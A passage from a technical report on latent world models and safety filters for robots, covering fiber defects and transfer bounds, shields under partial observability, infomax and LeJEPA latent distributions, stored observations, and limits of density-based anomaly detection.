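True safety is therefore at least the latent reading minus the defect. The reading itself can sink below zero because the latent model makes errors. The lowest it can go is −σ, where

σ = Lγ/α

Here γ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how fast the latent state changes, and L is the largest rate at which the reading changes with the latent state. Model error can push the reading down at a rate of at most Lγ. The filter requires that the reading, as predicted by the model, never fall faster than α times its current value. At −σ, the predicted reading must therefore rise at a rate of at least ασ = Lγ. This is enough to cancel the model error, so the actual reading cannot fall below −σ.

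Combining the two margins gives the transfer bound, the guarantee that carries over from the latent state to the physical world:

h(x) ≥ −(σ + D_max)

where D_max is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. This limit is negative, so by itself it does not guarantee safety. The designer has to build both margins into the filter by making it keep the reading well above zero, and then check that the filter can enforce the stricter limit.

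The two margins correspond to the two symmetry conditions. The defect comes from merging situations that differ in harm. Merging situations that evolve differently adds to the model error, because a model that uses only the latent state cannot predict both correctly.

Mootz and colleagues calculate the defect for their two-variable system with b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and no action. The visible variable stays at 0.5, and the hidden one starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact, so the model-error margin is zero. If a is positive, the hidden variable settles at 0.5/a. The table uses their formula for the defect, but the row for a = 0.25 was calculated for this report.

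| Stability a of the hidden variable | Latent reading | Fiber defect | Guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | unlimited | none |

With a = 0.8, the hidden variable never exceeds its largest starting value, 0.8. It reduces safety by at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which leaves a guaranteed 0.1. With a = 0.25, the hidden variable still settles, so the system is detectable, but the variable settles at 2 and true safety becomes negative. Detectability therefore ensures a finite margin, but that margin may be too large for the system to be safe. The latent reading is the same in every row.

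### Encoders that imitate equally well

Mootz and colleagues estimated the same margins for trained encoders, using 60 small networks on CartPole. Each network compressed the four physical variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed) into two numbers. All the networks learned to predict the latent state and to imitate an expert controller. Half of them, the readout encoders, were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent state.

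Safety was 1 in the centre of the track and 0 at either edge. The comparison left out one plain encoder because its controller drove the cart off the track.

| | Plain encoders | Readout encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

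The two groups imitated the expert equally well. Their model errors overlapped, and the average was higher for the readout encoders, so anyone who chose an encoder by model error might well have picked the wrong kind. The defects did not overlap. A defect of 0.803 is equivalent to moving the cart 1.6 metres from the centre of the track, and a defect of 0.032 to moving it about 6 centimetres.

A bound is usable if the reading can be high enough to cover both margins. The plain encoders' readings could never be that high, so the theorem could not certify any situation as safe for them. One run of the plain encoder excluded from the comparison illustrates the risk, because the cart reached the edge of the track while the calibrated reading was still 0.26.

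But 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment measured what the theorem could certify, not how safely the systems behaved. The defects are estimates from recorded runs, so even the 29 usable bounds are not guarantees. The count also depends on the filter's setting, dropping from 29 of 30 with α = 4 to 3 of 30 with α = 1. All the encoders received the exact physical state, which a robot with a camera does not have.

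### Acting safely for every possibility

A robot can also treat its latent state as the set of all situations that state might represent, and take only actions that are safe in all of them. Program verification has long relied on the same idea. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented a general theory that unified several ways of analysing programs. An analyser usually cannot run a program on every possible input, so it tracks a simplified description of the values each variable could take. The description is a sound over-approximation if it includes every possible value, even if it also includes some impossible ones.

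Suppose a program sets x to either −1 or 1 and then divides 10 by x. An analyser that records only the lowest and highest possible values stores the interval from −1 to 1. This interval contains zero, so the analyser warns about a division by zero that can never happen.

Cousot's online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, calls an analysis sound if all its conclusions about the real program are correct, and complete if it can prove every relevant property that is true. Incompleteness leads to false alarms. For properties such as safety, no automatic tool that always finishes can be both sound and complete for all programs, although some tools produce very few false alarms for particular kinds of programs.

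False alarms make a robot refuse safe actions. The two five-bit schemes for the eight warehouse shelves show how many safe actions it can end up refusing. The robot may drive under a shelf only if the shelf is sound in every situation that fits the robot's latent state. On average, four of the eight shelves are sound.

If the latent state records five shelves exactly, the robot has to avoid the other three. On average, 1.5 of those are sound, so it refuses 37.5% of the safe passages. With the Hamming code, the robot can never rule out a crack in any of seven shelves, so it avoids all seven and refuses 87.5% of the safe passages. The Hamming code makes fewer errors on average, but by this original calculation it is far worse for a robot that takes no risks.

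Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, apply the worst-case rule to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment. A component called a shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that keep the agent safe in all of them. Carr and colleagues mention switching on a light, which is usually safe but not if there is a gas leak. A shield would forbid switching it on as long as a leak is possible.

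The shield needs a model that includes every change that could happen, but it doesn't need their probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid certain states, the model may also include changes that never happen, which makes it an over-approximation. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also relies on an over-approximating model. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that shields can be too conservative and study how to phase them out after training.

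The rule is harder to apply to a learned encoder, because somebody has to work out which situations each latent state covers. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) consider where each physical state that shares a latent state could go next, so one latent state can have many successors. They divide the latent space into cells and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell that might follow. If every path from a cell reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, the guarantee covers every physical state that the encoder maps into that cell.

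Reed and colleagues' method restricts the encoder to a type of network whose fibers are all connected, and assumes that the dynamics are smooth. They demonstrate it on several systems, including one with 26 variables and a neural-network controller. Mootz and colleagues point out that restricting the encoder's design does not help with an encoder that is already trained.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, tested a worst-case check in a simulation of a drone that carries a load on a rod through a gate. The drone's exact state is unknown, so the researchers represented the possible states as a zonotope, a box-like shape that is easy to pass through a network. Passing it through the network gives a set of latent states that is certain to include the true one, and the filter uses the lowest safety reading in that set.

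The drone passed through the gate in all five test scenarios with the worst-case check, in two with the same fixed margin subtracted from every reading, and in only one when the filter used a single best estimate. The uncertainty was about 12 times larger for the vertical clearance than for the energy of the swinging load, so no single margin suited both. The fixed margin was 0.031, while the typical uncertainty in the vertical reading was 0.070. A vertical reading of 0.05 would therefore pass with the fixed margin but usually fail the worst-case check.

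In this case, the worst-case check was only slightly more conservative, giving a "safe" reading in 44.4% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the single estimate. But the test covered only five scenarios, and the model error was too large for the method's formal guarantee to apply. The set also covered only measurement error, not the fiber. A better sensor reduces measurement error but, as Mootz and colleagues note, does not make the encoder distinguish situations that it merges.

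Unnecessary restriction was much greater for the robot arm that poured from an opaque bottle. Kim and colleagues had calibrated its filters to accept only a small share of spills, and both filters allowed a full bottle to spill in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty, so pouring was harmless, the filter with a touch sensor let the arm pour in 60% of trials. The camera-only filter did so in 18%, because it could not distinguish an empty bottle from a full one. The overlap in the maze experiments measured the same kind of unnecessary restriction.

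### Hazards that nobody wrote down

All of these conditions require someone to specify what counts as harm. A designer can test for symmetry only if h is known, and the defect is a difference between values of h. A shield needs a list of states to avoid and a model that includes them. If the model doesn't include gas, the set of possible states never contains a leak, and the shield lets the robot switch on the light even during a leak.

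Learning the safety function from examples makes it easier to specify but does not remove the need to specify it. Nakamura and colleagues' filter learned to recognise failures from observations already labelled safe or unsafe. They note that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to those labelled observations and the world model's training data.

Detectability, which means that every hidden direction decays to zero, comes closest to protecting against unforeseen hazards. It makes the fiber defect finite for every linear safety function, including ones nobody has considered. But the size of the defect depends on the hazard. In the two-variable system with a = 0.8, the defect is 0.8 times ℓ, so it is 0.4 if ℓ is 0.5 and 4 if ℓ is 5. A designer who doesn't know about the hazard doesn't know ℓ, so they can't set the margin.

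Protecting against every conceivable hazard would not work. A robot required to act safely under all of them would have no permissible action, since even standing still is harmful under some. Blackwell's theorem implies that an encoder required to have zero defect for every safety function could discard only pure noise.

These methods therefore address lost detail about a known kind of harm, but they don't determine what to protect. They are still useful, because a safety function such as "no collisions above walking pace" covers many accidents that nobody has imagined individually, although it would not cover the lamp on the electrified box.

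### Broad proxies

Instead of a list of hazards, a robot could follow a broad rule, such as avoiding changes it can't undo. This would be a real improvement because the rule covers smashed vases, spilled acid and burned buildings without mentioning any of them. But it only works if the robot can tell that something has changed.

Suppose the robot checks the rule by using its world model to predict whether it could return to its original latent state. If the encoder discards information about vases, a room with an intact vase and a room with a smashed one can have the same latent state. The robot could then smash the vase, drive back to where it started and pass the check, even though the vase is still broken. In the two-variable system, the latent state never changes, so the robot appears to have changed nothing while the hidden variable grows without limit. Mootz and colleagues' impossibility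 result applies to any proxy computed only from the latent state and the actions.

Unfamiliarity is another possible proxy. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Their predictions tend to agree for transitions that resemble the training data and differ for others. The filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to be avoided, even if nobody has labelled the situation as dangerous. Seo and colleagues use held-out recordings to set the disagreement threshold so that most familiar transitions pass.

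Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated car that has to avoid two zones, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the car drove into that zone in the world model's simulation, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place, so an ordinary filter would have approved the manoeuvre. They report that their own filter steered systems away from both known and unseen failures, in simulation and with a real robot arm that played Jenga.

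This can catch some hazards that no designer listed. But the networks receive only the latent state and the action. If the encoder gives a smoke-filled aisle the same latent state as a familiar dusty one, the smoke cannot make their predictions differ. In the two-variable system, all of the networks could learn the exact rule dz/dt = u and agree perfectly throughout the failure. Harmful events can also be familiar, so if the training data include many unlabelled gas leaks, the networks may predict the next one with confidence.

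A proxy that reads the camera images directly can detect changes the encoder would discard, but it still misses anything the camera doesn't capture. It can also flag too many changes, because almost every image shows something irreversible, such as a new scratch or a little more dust on the floor. A robot that refused to cause any such change could not move, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. Their criterion can cover much more than a list of hazards would, but it still partly specifies what counts as harm.

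## Keeping more detail: what it buys and what it costs

Action reconstruction, separate safety encoders and extra training sensors all protect details that somebody has already thought of. A worst-case reading of the latent state limits the damage from a missing detail but does not recover it. To prepare for hazards that nobody has thought of, a designer could try to keep as much detail as possible in the latent state, store the original observations or have the robot look again.

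### Filling the latent state

Ralph Linsker's infomax principle (1988) is to choose the network whose output carries the most information about its input, I(X;Z), within the limits set by noise and size. Infomax has no target Y, so the part of the selection premise that concerns the training target does not hold. Infomax also makes the shortfall as small as the capacity allows.

If the latent state is too small to hold everything, however, it still has to drop some details, and infomax gives equal weight to every bit. Suppose the warehouse camera records eight bits about cracks and 10,000 bits about paint texture. A five-bit latent state can get the best possible score by holding five bits about texture and none about the cracks. If it instead holds five bits chosen at random from the 10,008, it keeps only 0.004 bits about the cracks on average.

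When the camera is noisy, infomax favours large signals. A normally distributed feature with 100 times the variance of the noise can supply ½ log₂(1 + 100) ≈ 3.3 bits, while one with a tenth of the noise's variance can supply only 0.07 bits. A shadow is therefore likely to take priority over a hairline crack that barely changes the picture.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) ask in *LeJEPA* how latent states should be distributed when the later task is unknown. They argue for an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, and designed the SIGReg penalty to produce it.

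Part of their argument concerns linear readers, which estimate a label from a weighted sum of the features. When somebody fits such a reader to a limited number of noisy examples, the total variance of its weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the features, where λ is a feature's variance. For two features with variance 1, the sum is 2. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the features have the same total variance, but the sum is 10.5, so the total variance of the weights is about five times as large.

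They make a similar argument for readers that average the labels of nearby training examples. If the examples are denser on one side of a new point, that side has too much influence on the average. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the average squared error from this effect.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- The total variance of the latent states is fixed.
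- For linear readers, the latent states being compared contain the same features and differ only in how they scale them.
- For readers that average nearby labels, the correct label is a smooth function of the latent state. In the nearest-neighbour version, its slope also has no preferred direction on average.

The theorem therefore concerns how to arrange the information in a latent state, and assumes that the information is there. Suppose the latent state is a single number. One encoder uses it to store a forklift's speed and another uses it to store the hum of a fan, and both rescale it so that its values follow the same bell curve. SIGReg gives both encoders the same score, although only the first can help the robot avoid the forklift. The prediction loss and the data therefore determine which encoder training produces, as they did for the balancing pole.

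Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, also dispute the recommended arrangement. They point out that it is best only when judged by its worst case over all tasks, whereas real tasks have structure. In the two-feature example, a task that depends only on the feature with variance 1.9 is easier to learn from the uneven latent state.

Das and Chaudhari also found that SIGReg can miss unused dimensions. SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto random lines and checks whether each projection looks like a standard bell curve. If the states occupy only 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance of the projections differs slightly from line to line. By their formulas, these differences have a variance of about 0.010, and random sampling in a batch of 256 pictures alone produces about 0.008. In their test, every batch they confined to 48 dimensions passed,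 as did 90% of those confined to 32. Checking more lines did not help, but larger batches did. They had optimised these batches to pass, so the acceptance rates do not apply to ordinary training. But they also found that encoders trained with LeJEPA used far fewer dimensions than were available.

On photographs in 100 classes, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy. A penalty that enforced the isotropic Gaussian more closely gave 80.0%, and dropping its requirement that a vector's length be independent of its direction raised this to 81.0%. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists other recent work that questions the isotropic Gaussian and proposes alternatives, such as a uniform distribution on a sphere. The choice of distribution affects the accuracy of later readers, but it doesn't determine whether the encoder records cracks.

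### Storing the raw record

Suppose the robot stores its camera frames as well as its latent states, and a manufacturer announces a month later that one of its paints is flammable. Engineers can train a paint detector and run it on the stored frames to find the affected shelves, even if the latent states hold no information about paint. The no-recovery premise is therefore false for the system as a whole, although the latent states are still incomplete.

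The extra storage is manageable. A 224-by-224-pixel camera recording 30 uncompressed frames a second produces about 390 gigabytes a day, while LeWorldModel's vectors take up about 2 gigabytes. Storing only one frame a second would reduce the 390 gigabytes to 13, but could miss a brief event such as a spark.

The robot could also store only the details that the latent state lacks. If each five-bit code stands for eight crack patterns, three more bits identify the pattern. The robot can plan with the five bits and keep the other three on disk, and all eight take up no more space than a full list of cracks.

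In 1991, William Equitz and Thomas Cover worked out when a coarse description can be extended in this way without waste, a property they called successive refinement. The condition is that the best coarse description contains nothing about the observations that the best fine one lacks. Quantities that follow a bell curve meet this condition when error is measured as the squared difference. If the robot encodes many speeds together, each bit per speed halves the typical error. Two bits reduce it to a quarter of its original size, and three more reduce it to 1/32, the same as using all five bits at once.

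Other descriptions combine less efficiently. Suppose a code records which half of a shelf a box stands on, and somebody later needs to know which third. The middle third straddles both halves, so the combined description has four possible values when three would be enough. More is wasted if the purpose changes completely. Five bits about paint don't help to list eight independent cracks, so the total is 13 bits instead of eight.

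A few wasted bits on a disk hardly matter for safety. A bigger problem is that somebody has to know what to look for in the stored frames, and know it in time. If the paint catches fire before the manufacturer's announcement, the frames can only help explain the accident and protect other warehouses, so storing them is most useful for hazards that recur or develop slowly.

### Looking again

Wentworth's argument that a robot must remember everything relevant to its possible tasks depends on the robot learning its task after it has finished observing. If a dispatcher names a shelf and the robot can inspect it on arrival, the robot needs one bit then, instead of eight bits in advance. The no-recovery premise also fails for the whole system, because the robot can get the missing information by looking again.

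A robot that can look again loses a dropped detail for good only if it looks too late or its encoder drops the detail every time. A warning lamp may have gone out by the time the robot returns, or the shelf may already have fallen. If the encoder gives cracked and sound shelves the same latent state from every angle, looking at the shelf again will not reveal the crack.

How much a second look helps depends on how the encoder loses information. If it always records the same five of eight shelves, looking again never reveals the other three. If it instead records all eight shelves five-eighths of the time and a blank otherwise, and the looks are independent, two looks will both produce blanks only 14% of the time. Moving closer may also help, because a crack that was too small to affect the latent state then covers more of the picture.

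*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* applies a similar idea during training. Its agents probe their environment to collect data that expose the factors relevant to their tasks, and a world model compresses these data into a compact latent state. The paper reports that the agents learn from less data and generalise better, including to new tasks. These results are encouraging, but the agents probe for factors that affect control, so they could miss that paint is flammable, because this does not affect how a robot moves. Some probing is also dangerous, such as pushing a shelf to find out whether it is cracked.

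The robot also needs a reason to go back and look, such as a blank code or a safety rule that cannot exclude a known danger. It has no such reason if the latent state matches a familiar, safe scene and nobody has mentioned paint.

### What extra detail costs

A later learner can mistake any irrelevant detail in a latent state for a cause. Suppose engineers have ten shelves labelled "collapsed" or "stood", and the latent state keeps the crack and all 10,000 bits about texture. If each texture bit is a fair coin toss, it matches all ten labels with probability 1/2¹⁰. On average, about ten texture bits will match, and a learner with only these ten examples has no reason to choose the crack over any of them.

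With 20 labelled shelves, the expected number of chance matches falls to 0.01, so enough data can solve this problem. But accidents are rare, and engineers may have only a few examples of a new hazard. If the encoder has already dropped the texture, their task becomes easier when the hazard is a crack but impossible when it is the paint.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine made a broader case for compression in *Robust Predictable Control* (2021). Training penalizes their agent for each bit it takes from its observations that its own model could not have predicted from the previous latent state and action. The agent can therefore use fewer bits by predicting better or by choosing situations that are easier to predict. For example, a car that keeps its distance needs fewer bits than one that tailgates and overtakes, which has to watch the traffic closely. They report up to five times the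 reward of a standard information bottleneck at the same number of bits, and their agents were more robust.

They also prove a bound on how much an agent loses if it stops receiving observations and relies entirely on its model's predictions. If C is the information it normally uses in an episode and R_max is the highest possible return, the expected loss is at most

R_max √(C/2)

The bound is a tenth of the maximum return at C = 0.02, but it equals the maximum at C = 2 and so guarantees nothing there. The result is therefore a strong guarantee only for agents that need to observe very little.

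The preference for predictable situations can make an agent safer by steering it away from risky manoeuvres. But a latent model can also be accurate because it has left out the hazard, as in the two-variable system where a hidden variable grew without limit. Eysenbach and colleagues note in a footnote that omitting bits can turn a fully observed task into a partially observed one, so they give their agent a memory of earlier observations. However, memory cannot restore a detail that the encoder always drops.

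*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) analyses when latent prediction is better than reconstructing the input, using linear models that learn from altered copies of each input. A reconstruction model rebuilds the original from an altered copy, while a joint-embedding model, the family to which JEPAs belong, gives two altered copies of the same input similar codes. Each input mixes irrelevant noise with components that matter for later tasks, and a good encoder keeps only those components.

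A simple case of their formulas shows the difference. Suppose the encoder can keep only one component. The important component has a variance of 1, and the alterations disturb it with noise that also has a variance of 1. The irrelevant component has a variance of γ, and the designer disturbs it with artificial noise that has α² times that variance. With unlimited data, the joint-embedding model drops the irrelevant component if

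α² > 1

and the reconstruction model drops it if

α² > 2γ − 1

When γ is 0.6, reconstruction needs less artificial noise because α² only has to exceed 0.2, but when γ is 4, α² has to exceed 7. Reconstruction favours large features, whereas joint embedding favours features that stay the same between copies. More data cannot compensate for badly chosen alterations in either model, although it can in a model trained on labels.

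Van Assel and colleagues then tested deep networks on corrupted photographs. From the mildest corruption to the most severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which reconstructs images, and by 10.5% and 12.4% for the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL. This result supports latent prediction when irrelevant detail is prominent, as it often is in real images. But whoever designs the alterations decides what is irrelevant. If the copies differ in brightness, the encoder learns to ignore brightness and may miss the glow of a fire.

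World models provide similar evidence. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) replaced image reconstruction in a Dreamer-style agent with prediction of the next frame's code. Their agent clearly outperformed DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, on four navigation tasks that require memory, and matched it on standard control tasks. The agents had the same model size and amount of training, and the comparison covered five random seeds.

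After training the world models, Bredis and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct images from the latent states. In the examples they show, important objects stayed visible over time with their model but faded with DreamerV3. So a training objective that includes every pixel, as DreamerV3's does, does not guarantee that the latent state keeps the details that matter. The gains also depended on predicting the next frame's code, and almost disappeared when the model had to match the current frame's code instead.

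Compression can also hurt performance. Saanum and colleagues penalized the information that a model uses to predict changes in its latent state. This raised the average score on 26 Atari games from 61.5% to 67.1% of human performance, but scores on some games fell. They suggest that adjusting the penalty for each game might help. An engineer can adjust it after seeing a low score, but a hazard that hasn't occurred yet doesn't lower any score.

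### Perfect models and undetected hazards

If a world model kept every detail and calculated exactly how likely each observation was, a robot might seem able to treat any improbable observation as a warning, without a list of hazards.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this fails for continuous measurements even if the model is perfect. Such a model assigns each observation a probability density, the probability per unit on the chosen measurement scale. Changing the scale changes the density without adding or removing any information.

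For example, let x be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, between 0 and 1, with density 2x. The robot is seldom close to the wall, so the density is low there. Now describe the same situations by y = x², or by w = x⁴. Anyone who knows one of these numbers can calculate the others, but their densities are very different:

| Distance from the wall | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
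|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 m | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags low densities would flag the position near the wall if it used x and the position far from the wall if it used x⁴. With x², it could not distinguish them. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some invertible change of description makes the density the same everywhere, and that other changes can produce almost any ranking by density. This matters for learned latent states because training sets their scale.

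Earlier experiments had shown that density is an unreliable warning sign. When generative models were trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, their density estimates did not mark pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is either lower or higher than that of typical samples. This worked in many difficult cases, but results varied drastically between models. Le Lan and Dinh show that it also fails after a change of description that makes the density uniform, because every input is then equally typical.

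This objection applies only partly to digital pictures, because there are finitely many of them and their probabilities don't depend on a scale. But almost every detailed picture is extremely improbable, including every picture of a safe aisle with its particular pattern of dust. Someone still has to decide which improbable features deserve attention, and Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions explicitly.

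Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that no detector can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. For example, a gas leak might leave the camera's pictures unchanged. A detector that gives false alarms for 5% of ordinary pictures will then also raise an alarm for 5% of the pictures taken during the leak, however accurately it estimates the pictures' probabilities.

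Compression sometimes makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, researchers trained classifiers on pictures of clothing and tested them on random noise, handwritten digits, upside-down clothing and pictures altered to fool them. Two classifiers trained with a bottleneck detected all four kinds almost perfectly, far better than an ordinary network that relied on the uncertainty of its own classifications. The number of bits the encoder used for a picture was often the most useful warning sign, but a third bottleneck classifier provided the same measure and still did not detect unfamiliar pictures reliably.
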